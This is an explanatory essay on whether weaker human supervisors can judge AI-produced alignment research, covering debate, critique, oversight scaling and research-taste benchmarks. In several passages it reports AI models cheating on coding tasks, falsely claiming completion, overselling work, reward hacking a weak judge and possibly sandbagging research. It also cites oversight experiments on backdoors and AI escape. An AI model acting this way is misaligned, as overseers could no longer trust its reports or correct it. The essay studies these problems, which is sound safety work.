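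A few participants discovered excellent but complicated sorting methods. These methods tended to survive in populations where learners could choose whom to learn from. Where learners could not choose, the methods often died out, and people settled on worse ones that were easier to pass on.

Choosing whom to watch makes a large difference even when copying is unreliable. Suppose 5 people in a generation of 100 find an excellent method, and anyone who watches a person using it has a 50% chance of copying it. If each learner watches a random person, only 2 or 3 people in the next generation will have the method, and after two more generations it will probably be gone. If every learner can identify and watch one of the 5, about 50 people in the next generation will have it, and it will remain that common as long as learners keep choosing well.

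Research taste is also rare and hard to copy, so it may survive partly because ambitious students seek out mentors who have it. If a laboratory assigned students to supervisors at random, it would produce cleaner data on mentoring but might lose some of its best judgment within a few academic generations.

Choosing whom to imitate works only if learners can tell who is good. Anyone can check within minutes whether a sorting method puts numbers in order quickly, but the signs of good research are much slower to appear and less reliable. In Ma and colleagues' data, a newcomer who chose by early citation records would have passed over the students of future prizewinners.

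## Arguments over whether a weaker supervisor can judge research

A student who chooses a good mentor has recognized good research before being able to do it. People who supervise very capable AI researchers may likewise have to judge work they could not have produced. One of the main disagreements about automating alignment research is whether they can do this.

### Leike's case for judging

Jan Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people don't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build an AI system to do alignment research and then check its work. Leike thinks this would work because "evaluation is easier than generation".

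In many areas, judging something is easier than doing it. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. For many mathematical problems, checking a proposed solution seems much faster than finding one.

Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet review committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper.

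Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, so 77 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks. With the same acceptance rate and 77 per cent agreement, each would reject 46 per cent of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers do learn something in 12 hours, but whether a paper is accepted still depends a lot on who reads it. Reviewers are also usually about as expert as the authors, and they can see the results, while a supervisor choosing a research direction has no results to look at.

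Leike also argues that if people can't evaluate alignment research, human researchers face the same problem, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is a good reply to people who distrust all research by AI systems. But recognizing a solution when someone explains it is easier than predicting, two years earlier, which project will lead to it.

### Judging a direction before there are results

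In most of Leike's examples, the judge can see the outcome. He admits it is an open question how much easier evaluation is than doing the work when there is no feedback from the real world, such as when reviewing code without running it. If the code might contain a hidden flaw, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. A research proposal is similar, because the only way to test it is to do the project.

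The principle also compares how hard two tasks are for the same person. Most people would find it easier to judge string theory than to produce it, but they would be bad at both. A weaker supervisor can succeed only if the advantage of judging over producing is larger than the gap in ability between the supervisor and the AI system. Leike's examples don't show how large that advantage is for research direction.

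Leike seems to share some of this worry. He thinks alignment researchers could gain a lot from AI help in finding better projects, but this is the work he would least like to give models if he weren't confident they were aligned.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, people check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", which covers physics, biology and much of alignment research, they use experiments or mathematics, but also have to interpret the results. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. People have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research, and still disagree about a lot of it.

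Research is conceptual in this sense if there is no test for it, whatever kind of thinking it takes. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Decisions about research direction fall into both of the last two categories. Whether to run one more experiment is a question for normal science, since the result will soon show whether it was worthwhile. Choosing which programme to spend three years on is mostly conceptual, because the evidence won't exist until long after the decision. Carlsmith lists prioritizing between empirical projects as something conceptual work can help with. People in a field may therefore be able to check every result and still have no good way to check their choice of what to study.

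### Plausible work that is wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the opposing case in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their argument applies even if AI systems aren't trying to sabotage research. They are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An important example they give is steering a body of research, which includes deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

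Human scientists also make large errors of judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without evidence for it, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't always catch their errors in time, because developers might deploy a dangerous system based on a mistaken safety assessment.

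This argument is weaker for choosing research directions than for assessing safety, because a bad choice of project usually just wastes time. It is stronger if time is short or the whole field neglects the same danger.

Bowkis and colleagues also think reviewers will find AI systems' mistakes harder to catch than people's. Training a model on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's papers have an obvious flaw and another 5 per cent have a subtle one. If training removes only the obvious flaws, reviewers will stop finding problems and may conclude that the work is sound, even though 5 per cent of the papers still have a subtle flaw.

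Current models misreport their work in ways that reviewers often catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of samples. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models oversell their work mostly on larger and harder tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike acknowledges similar behaviour in earlier models, although he thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

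Asking more copies of the same model may not help, because they share their errors. Suppose each copy endorses a good research direction 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 40 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent and the direction were equally likely to be good or bad, ten endorsements would leave a 0.1 per cent chance that it was bad. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a blind spot, in which case every copy endorses bad directions as often as good ones. The chance that the direction is bad after ten endorsements is then about 9 per cent, and more endorsements would barely reduce it.

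A supervisor gains from picking among many proposals only if the proposals differ, and using different models may help less than hoped. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers converged on similar ideas. They argue that AI critics can't fix this because critics only reorder ideas the underlying model has already produced.

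Bisht and colleagues also cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as much as others, though more productive scientists may simply have been quicker to adopt it. AI adoption also reduced the range of topics studied by almost 5 per cent. A supervisor who approves projects one at a time could easily miss this kind of narrowing, even if every project is sound.

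Anthropic gave the argument about weak judges as one reason for choosing to automate work on alignment failures that already have public benchmarks. The benchmarks replace a person's opinion of each result, but someone still has to decide which failures are worth working on.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith thinks some of these worries set the standard too high. At first, people only need to get research from AI systems that is as good as the best human work, and then use a great deal of it. Scientists already judge each other's work at that level, so evaluating it should be much easier than judging a superintelligence.

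He also points out that companies will want AI systems to do good research in biology and other sciences, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same problems. But he concedes that the solutions may come too late, and that a mistake in a safety assessment could do far more harm than a failed drug project.

Carlsmith replies that people could automate normal science first and use it to improve how they evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce the results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

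This isn't circular, because the automated researchers would begin with questions that people can check. It works less well for choosing research directions, because laboratories rarely learn how the projects they rejected would have turned out.

### How AI could help a weak judge

Researchers have proposed several ways for a supervisor to use AI to judge work that would otherwise be too difficult. They test such methods with sandwiching experiments, so called because the AI model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

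1. Researchers choose a task that experts can do well and non-experts can't.
2. Non-experts attempt it with an AI model's help but no help from experts.
3. Experts check the answers, to see how much of the gap between the two groups the model's help closed.
4. Researchers change the kind of help and try again.

In 2022, Anthropic reported early experiments of this kind in which a language model improved people's performance. To apply the method to research direction, newcomers could choose between projects with a model's help, and experienced researchers could rate their choices. But the experienced researchers might be wrong, which is also the weakness of Olah's rating exercise. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that the model hasn't seen, so that the choices can be checked against what happened.

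Leike favours recursive reward modelling, which relies on criticism. One model writes a research plan, and a second model lists its flaws. The supervisor reads both and rates the plan, and developers use the ratings to train the first model. If the supervisor can't tell whether a criticism is valid, another model helps to evaluate it. This continues until the remaining questions are simple enough for a person to answer. Leike also describes the basic idea in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he suggests that people become evaluators and get help from AI.

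Critiques can be useful even when the critic is not very capable. In one of Leike's examples, a model's critiques helped people find 50 per cent more flaws than they found alone. But a model may be able to detect flaws that it doesn't report. Leike's team found surprisingly little of this underreporting, though it was no less of a problem in larger models.

Leike would discard work that depends on a model's intuition if the model can't give evidence for it. This makes sense for code, and he accepts that it would sometimes mean losing correct work. The same rule could do much more harm when applied to choosing research directions. If taste is partly tacit, a capable AI researcher might have good reasons for preferring a project but be unable to explain them, and the project would be rejected under this rule.

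In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each can win by exposing mistakes in the other's argument. Ideally the judge doesn't need to follow both arguments in full, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can settle.

Theorists have designed versions of debate with mathematical guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents one whose guarantees hold even in the worst case, while a recent earlier protocol's held only on average. These guarantees concern whether an AI system's output is correct, but a research direction is rarely correct or incorrect in that sense.

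A debate could still help when the choice of direction depends on a fact. For example, before Kwa started his circuit discovery project, an AI opponent might have told him about the paper that overlapped with it. But the case for a direction usually consists of many uncertain considerations, several of which may depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols cannot satisfactorily combine such judgments. Experts may also still disagree on some of the smaller questions.

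Carlsmith doubts that any of these methods can close an arbitrarily large gap. He thinks a huge team of average crowd workers would struggle to evaluate new string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AI systems debate the theory.

### Experiments on debate

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent or detect its deception. The researchers rated the models using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model, would do when the last model was 400 points above the first overseer.

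| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game with a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate gave judges almost no advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time, even though debate looks much better than the other games. More encouragingly, stronger models made better judges on most of the question sets, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Improving the judge may therefore help a lot. However, researchers only prompted the models to play these games and did not train the debaters to win.

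People seem to learn something from debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but it didn't improve when a single AI consultant argued for one answer. Judges chose between only two answers, so 57.6 per cent is not far above chance. They began below 50 per cent partly because the researchers deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic.

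Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, but weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, so a few supervisors may do better than one.

A persuasive debater can also mislead people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used tricks such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or fallacies. The tricks moved judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary padding may mislead people less. A system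 trained to win debates might find more effective tricks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Hearing from the critic helped the judge in three of the five pairs, compared with hearing only from the proposer. In those three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them.

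A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. If this holds for research, a busy supervisor could ask for one independent critique of a plan and spend the remaining time checking it. But five pairs of models is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to less clear-cut work.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, using its verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the trained model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed near the peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per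 cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but that left less room for complicated objections. Making the judge weaker sped up the reward hacking, although an extra round of debate could compensate.

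The judges in these experiments evaluated factual claims, detective stories, code, puzzles and mathematics, all with answers the researchers already knew. None of the experiments asked a judge to choose a research direction. A direct test could take pairs of finished projects, hide the results and have two models debate which project was more promising. Elasky and colleagues' account implies that the debate would help only if the critic judged projects better than the supervisor did.

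### How AI researchers differ from PhD students

A PhD supervisor also judges work they didn't do and may not fully understand. Several things that make this manageable with a student may be missing with an AI researcher, though some other parts of supervision are easier.

| Difference | PhD student | AI researcher | Which is easier to supervise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether feedback outlasts the project | The student can remember it | It disappears unless developers save it or train on it | The student at present; the AI if training on feedback works |
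| Volume of output | A few papers a year | Possibly more than anyone can read | The student, though an AI can test more ideas |
| Pressure to satisfy the judge | The student wants approval but also has other readers | Training may reward approval directly | The student |
| Aims | The supervisor usually has good evidence that the student wants to do good research | The system may have different aims | The student |
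| Supervisor's own experience | The supervisor used to do the same work | The supervisor has done research, but not in the way an AI does it | The student |
| Records and repeated trials | Much of the work leaves no record, and nobody can repeat a PhD | People can save logs and rerun a project | The AI |

A large volume of papers makes careful review difficult. A supervisor with ten hours a week for reading can spend all of them on one student's draft, but has only 12 minutes each for 50 papers from AI agents. With so little time, the supervisor is likely to miss more mistakes in each paper, and across many more papers.

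Students also try to please their supervisors, as Olah noticed. But a student gets a few dozen verdicts over a PhD, while training can adjust a model to a judge's preferences over many thousands of attempts. Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when a model keeps improving but its judge doesn't.

Work that looks good is weaker evidence of quality when the researcher may have different aims from the supervisor. Carlsmith explains that people trust a colleague's research partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right. They may have much less evidence that an AI system is trying to do so. A system with aims of its own might even deliberately do worse research than it could.

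Supervisors' experience helps them notice mistakes they once made, but AI systems may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for hidden aims and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Today's supervisors have at least done alignment research themselves, but their successors may not have if agents take over the work that junior researchers used to learn from.

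Students and AI models are closer when it comes to learning from feedback. A student is more likely to remember a comment, but if developers successfully train it into a model, every copy of the model benefits. Both also have to use the advice well, and in some open-ended projects agents received sound criticism but used it badly.

The clearest advantage of AI researchers is that people can experiment on them. A supervisor can give an agent a comment on the second day of a project, rerun the project without the comment, and compare the results over many repetitions. Nobody can rerun a student's project this way, which is why the career records leave so much doubt about what mentors contribute.

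## Tests of research taste in language models

An AI agent with good research taste would need less supervision, and a supervisor with poor taste could ask it for advice. Language models are not trained by working beside a mentor, but they are trained on far more papers than any student has read. Research communities also leave records of what they value, such as which papers were cited, which journals accepted them and which methods worked. Researchers have trained models on these records and tested how closely models' choices already match those of human researchers.

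### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They trained two models in three steps:

1. From 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv, an online repository, they paired papers of the same field and age where one had significantly more citations than the other. This gave 720,341 pairs.
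2. They showed a language model the titles, abstracts and dates of each pair and had it reason about which paper had more citations. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. They call the trained model Scientific Judge.
3. They gave a second model a highly cited paper and had it propose several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. They call this model Scientific Thinker.

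Both models learned by having their answers to the same question compared with each other. The training method gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the judge answers a question eight times and is right six times. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely, without giving the judge any explanation of why one paper did better than the other.

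The table shows the accuracy of a judge built on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same period | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025, after the training data ends | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
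| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the first test without such training, so a leading model could already predict citations about as well as the specialist.

The judge's accuracy might come only from recognizing famous people's work or fashionable topics. To check this, Tong and colleagues tested 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member, and 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, which makes these explanations less likely.

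But some of the improvement has little to do with taste. Tong and colleagues asked every question twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and gave credit only if the model was right both times. A model that always picks the first paper scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 25 per cent. One of the smallest models went from 5.3 to 61.9 per cent, and much of that gain must have come from learning to pick the same paper in both orders.

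The evidence that Scientific Thinker has better ideas is weaker. Three other language models compared its ideas with those of the same model before training, and preferred the new ones 81.5 per cent of the time. But when Tong and colleagues instead trained the model with a judge that hadn't learned from citations, it still won 73 per cent of comparisons. Two equally good models would each win half, so 23 of the 31.5 points above 50 didn't depend on the judge learning from citations. The model may partly have learned to write ideas that language models prefer. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

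### Learning from journals and experiments

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations as a training signal because they build up over years, depend on a journal's prestige and an author's connections, and aren't available when someone is deciding whether to pursue an idea. They used editors' decisions instead. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and reduced each article to a short pitch of its research question and theory, without methods or results. They then trained models to predict an article's tier from its pitch, using about 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field.

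Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The best of the trained models in each field scored between 55.0 per cent in public administration and 85.5 per cent in psychology, while GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9 per cent without the training. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Their majority vote was right on 41.6 per cent of the pitches that did not end in a tie, while the best of the trained models was right on 59.2 per cent of all pitches.

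Gong and colleagues' other results suggest that untrained models have more taste than this implies. When asked which of two management pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0 per cent of the time before training and 84.3 per cent afterwards. The untrained model could usually tell which pitch was better, but not where the field draws its lines between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 also had trouble with the tiers, and put 87 per cent of management pitches in the same one. A supervisor choosing between proposals needs only the ranking, which training improved much less than the sorting into tiers.

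The models may also have learned which topics and phrases the top journals favour. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would also do well if this were the explanation, but untrained models haven't been taught which phrases go with which tier. Shortening the pitches is a better test. The smallest GPT-4.1 model's score fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent, so it had depended heavily on wording, while the full-sized model's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent. Little of what the models learned about management carried over to the other fields, where they averaged between 32 and 38 per cent.

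Experiments give a more objective signal than journals. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on several benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method did better, and let it search older papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, the trained model was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent without the training. Its accuracy hardly changed when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas.

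They also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. The system got 29 right, and a majority vote of five researchers got 22. Choosing the best-performing researcher for each topic after the fact gave 27 correct answers. This is good evidence that the task is hard for experts, but 45 pairs are too few to show by how much the system beats them.

In both studies, models learned better from bare examples than from written reasoning. When Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, it scored about 48 per cent. Gong and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning its way to the right tier, and it reached only 40.3 per cent in management. Polanyi would have expected this if taste is mostly tacit. But Scientific Judge wrote out its reasoning and still learned well, so poor explanations or an unsuitable training method could also explain the weak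 results.

Published papers report few failures, which limits what a model can learn from them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four universities, used more than 2,600 records of real experiments on training and running language models. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments raised the correlation between its predicted ranking of new experiments and the true ranking by 0.27. When models used this knowledge to choose which experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 15.8 per cent larger than without it. With knowledge from a different research setting, it was 11.6 per cent larger. Adding such knowledge could help more than switching to another model, so an agent's notes on its own experiments may be worth keeping.

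*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for this task predicted which idea would do better at least as accurately as frontier models. It did not test whether using these predictions leads to better research.

### Choosing between research directions

*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) ranked 38 papers by how quickly they gathered citations. All the papers were about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly at predicting the ranking from summaries of the papers' ideas. Models did much better on Tong and colleagues' pairs, which may be because those pairs differed widely in citations and came from whole fields. *TastyBench* has no human results for comparison, and Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citation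 speed partly measures prestige and access to computing power.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tests taste by asking models what a project should do next, instead of using citations. Trehan and Chopra described the goal and results of 19 recent machine learning papers. For each paper, the model chose between a next step that its authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders.

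The eight models, which included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, chose the authors' direction in both orders on 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs. In a pilot study on 23 of the pairs, ten people chose it 61.1 per cent of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so their score isn't comparable with the models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest, changed its answer with the order on another 17.5 per cent of pairs. Counting half of those, because it chose the authors' direction in one of the two orders, raises its score to about 76 per cent, which is higher than the people's.

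Agreement with authors is a weak sign of taste, though. Always picking the option worded more like the project description would have matched the authors on 80 per cent of pairs, more than any model did. Trehan and Chopra accept that the option the authors didn't choose may sometimes be better, so they describe disagreement as a difference in preference rather than an error. When models consistently disagreed with authors, they often chose the option that tested whether a method works at larger scale or in more settings.

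*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the test most relevant to supervising alignment research. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a strong, confident preference after discussion. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance.

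Pairwise accuracy can be converted to the correlation *r* in the earlier model of choosing among proposals. If scores and true values are jointly normal and the pairs are random, then

probability of picking the better proposal = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to *r* = 0.31, which would make Fable 5 about as useful as the weaker supervisor in that model. The true *r* is probably lower, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference. With 92 pairs, each model's accuracy is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

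Some of the models' errors look fixable. Each proposal answered a particular question, and models gave too much weight to how directly it did so. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer.

Baig and colleagues also tried something close to sparse supervision by showing models examples of the researchers' scores and comments. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, making the same mistake as the student who decides that a mentor likes pictures.

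A reader on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal by themselves and another four discussing it. A supervisor with many proposals to review may have no more time, but the test doesn't measure how well people or models would judge after a day's work.

Models may also miss serious flaws. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 machine learning proposals with reviewers' soundness scores. A later paper on research taste cites their work as showing that models rate unsound ideas as sound.

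### Proposing what a community will study

Choosing between two given options leaves out much of research taste. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same four areas of computer science published in 2026.

They measured agreement in citations by dividing the number of references two documents shared by the number that appeared in either list. To measure agreement in ideas, they had a language model summarize each document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A part of a 2026 paper counted as matched if at least one similar proposal shared it. Rare matches counted for more, with a weight of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that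 part. In machine learning systems, 4.0 per cent of papers shared an approach with another paper and 42.6 per cent shared a motivation, so the weights were 4.6 for approach and 1.2 for motivation.

Human papers often don't match each other, so Zhong and colleagues used the agreement between them as the human baseline. AI agents reached about 26 per cent of that baseline on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. The agents matched people's problems and motivations much more often than their approaches or plans.

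One example concerns models that use only some of their components at a time and are slowed by loading the ones they need. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses components to reuse recent ones. An agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which components it would need next. Both approaches address the same problem, and the agent's could be perfectly good.

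Zhong and colleagues told some agents only their research area, gave others a topic, and gave others a map of popular problems and methods. A fourth group could read other agents' proposals. These differences changed how varied the proposals were but hardly affected how well they matched human research. The map usually gave the worst match on citations. A large gap between the proposals and human research remained even when there were as many proposals as human papers.

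None of the six models was among the strongest available, and several were small or cheap versions, so stronger models might do better. But it isn't clear that a higher match would mean better taste. The table compares each model's match on ideas with the overall rating its proposals got from expert reviewers. The match figures come from agents that could read each other's proposals and are averaged over the four areas.

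| Source | Match with 2026 papers (%) | Reviewers' rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9 | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3 | 46.9 |
| Human papers | 12.3 | 49.5 |

Models whose proposals matched papers better tended to get lower ratings. Vague proposals may match more papers because they specify less. The reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the exact ranking of the models is unreliable, but Llama 4 Scout's result alone is a reason not to train agents to maximize the match score.

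The expert review is better evidence that the proposals were worse than human research. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. The proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation, but 20 points lower on expected success. The proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success, which suggests that most were not brilliant ideas people had overlooked. However, reviewers identified 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, so a low opinion of AI research could have affected their ratings.

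Expected success matters because an idea can look better on paper than in practice. In a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, more than 100 natural language processing researchers judged ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from experts. In a follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and the model's advantage narrowed. A supervisor who selects the most exciting proposals may therefore favour an AI agent's ideas more than their results justify.

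Wen, Si and colleagues tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas from this research, and it predicted the better of two ideas 63.6 per cent of the time. That is well below its 77 per cent accuracy on published work, but encouraging because the system could not have seen the results of the unpublished ideas.

### How far reviewers agree

All these tests compare models with human judgments, which are unreliable. The 77 per cent agreement that Leike cites comes from an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, when two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A 2014 experiment had almost the same result.

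The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. Reviewers are therefore least reliable at identifying the best papers, which is the most important judgment if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest.

The committees' average scores correlated at 0.59. If their errors were independent, each committee's scores would correlate at √0.59, or about 0.77, with whatever quality both committees were judging. That would make a committee a fairly good judge of finished papers. In *TASTE*, individual researchers reading proposals agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussion, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement. It rose to 68 per cent only for preferences that researchers still held with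 strong confidence afterwards.

That result is a reason to be cautious about Olah's rating exercise, in which a mentor rates twenty ideas in an hour, because the safety researchers had twice as long for each proposal. A mentor's ratings may be more useful when the ideas differ more in quality, but a student should probably ignore small differences between ratings and ask which ones the mentor feels sure about.

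Reviewers can also be wrong when they agree. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations among the 414 accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to be cited more. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which would weaken any correlation, but the result still suggests that reviewers are more useful for ruling out bad ideas than for finding the best one.

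Citations can't show who was right, because they also depend on visibility. If their correlation with a paper's true worth were 0.5, even a model that predicted citations perfectly would improve the choice of proposals only half as much as a perfect judge would. Tong and colleagues add that some important papers get few citations at first. A judge trained on early citations would tend to undervalue such papers.

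Cortes and Lawrence see some value in inconsistency, since different reviewers make different mistakes and a good paper rejected by one committee may be accepted by the next. If thousands of agents used a single trained judge to choose their projects, they would lose this protection and all neglect the same kinds of good idea.

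## Automated alignment researchers on problems with a score

Judging proposals in advance matters less if an AI agent can easily try many of them and a trusted score shows which ones worked. In two experiments at Anthropic, teams of agents worked on alignment problems that met these conditions and scored much higher than people had. Nobody directed the agents' research from day to day, but people made many of the important decisions before the agents started, above all what to measure.

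### Weak-to-strong supervision

The first experiment took its problem from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a small model could train a larger one to do better than the small model itself. They used this procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task and measure its accuracy. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This model is the student.
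3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well the student could have done. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

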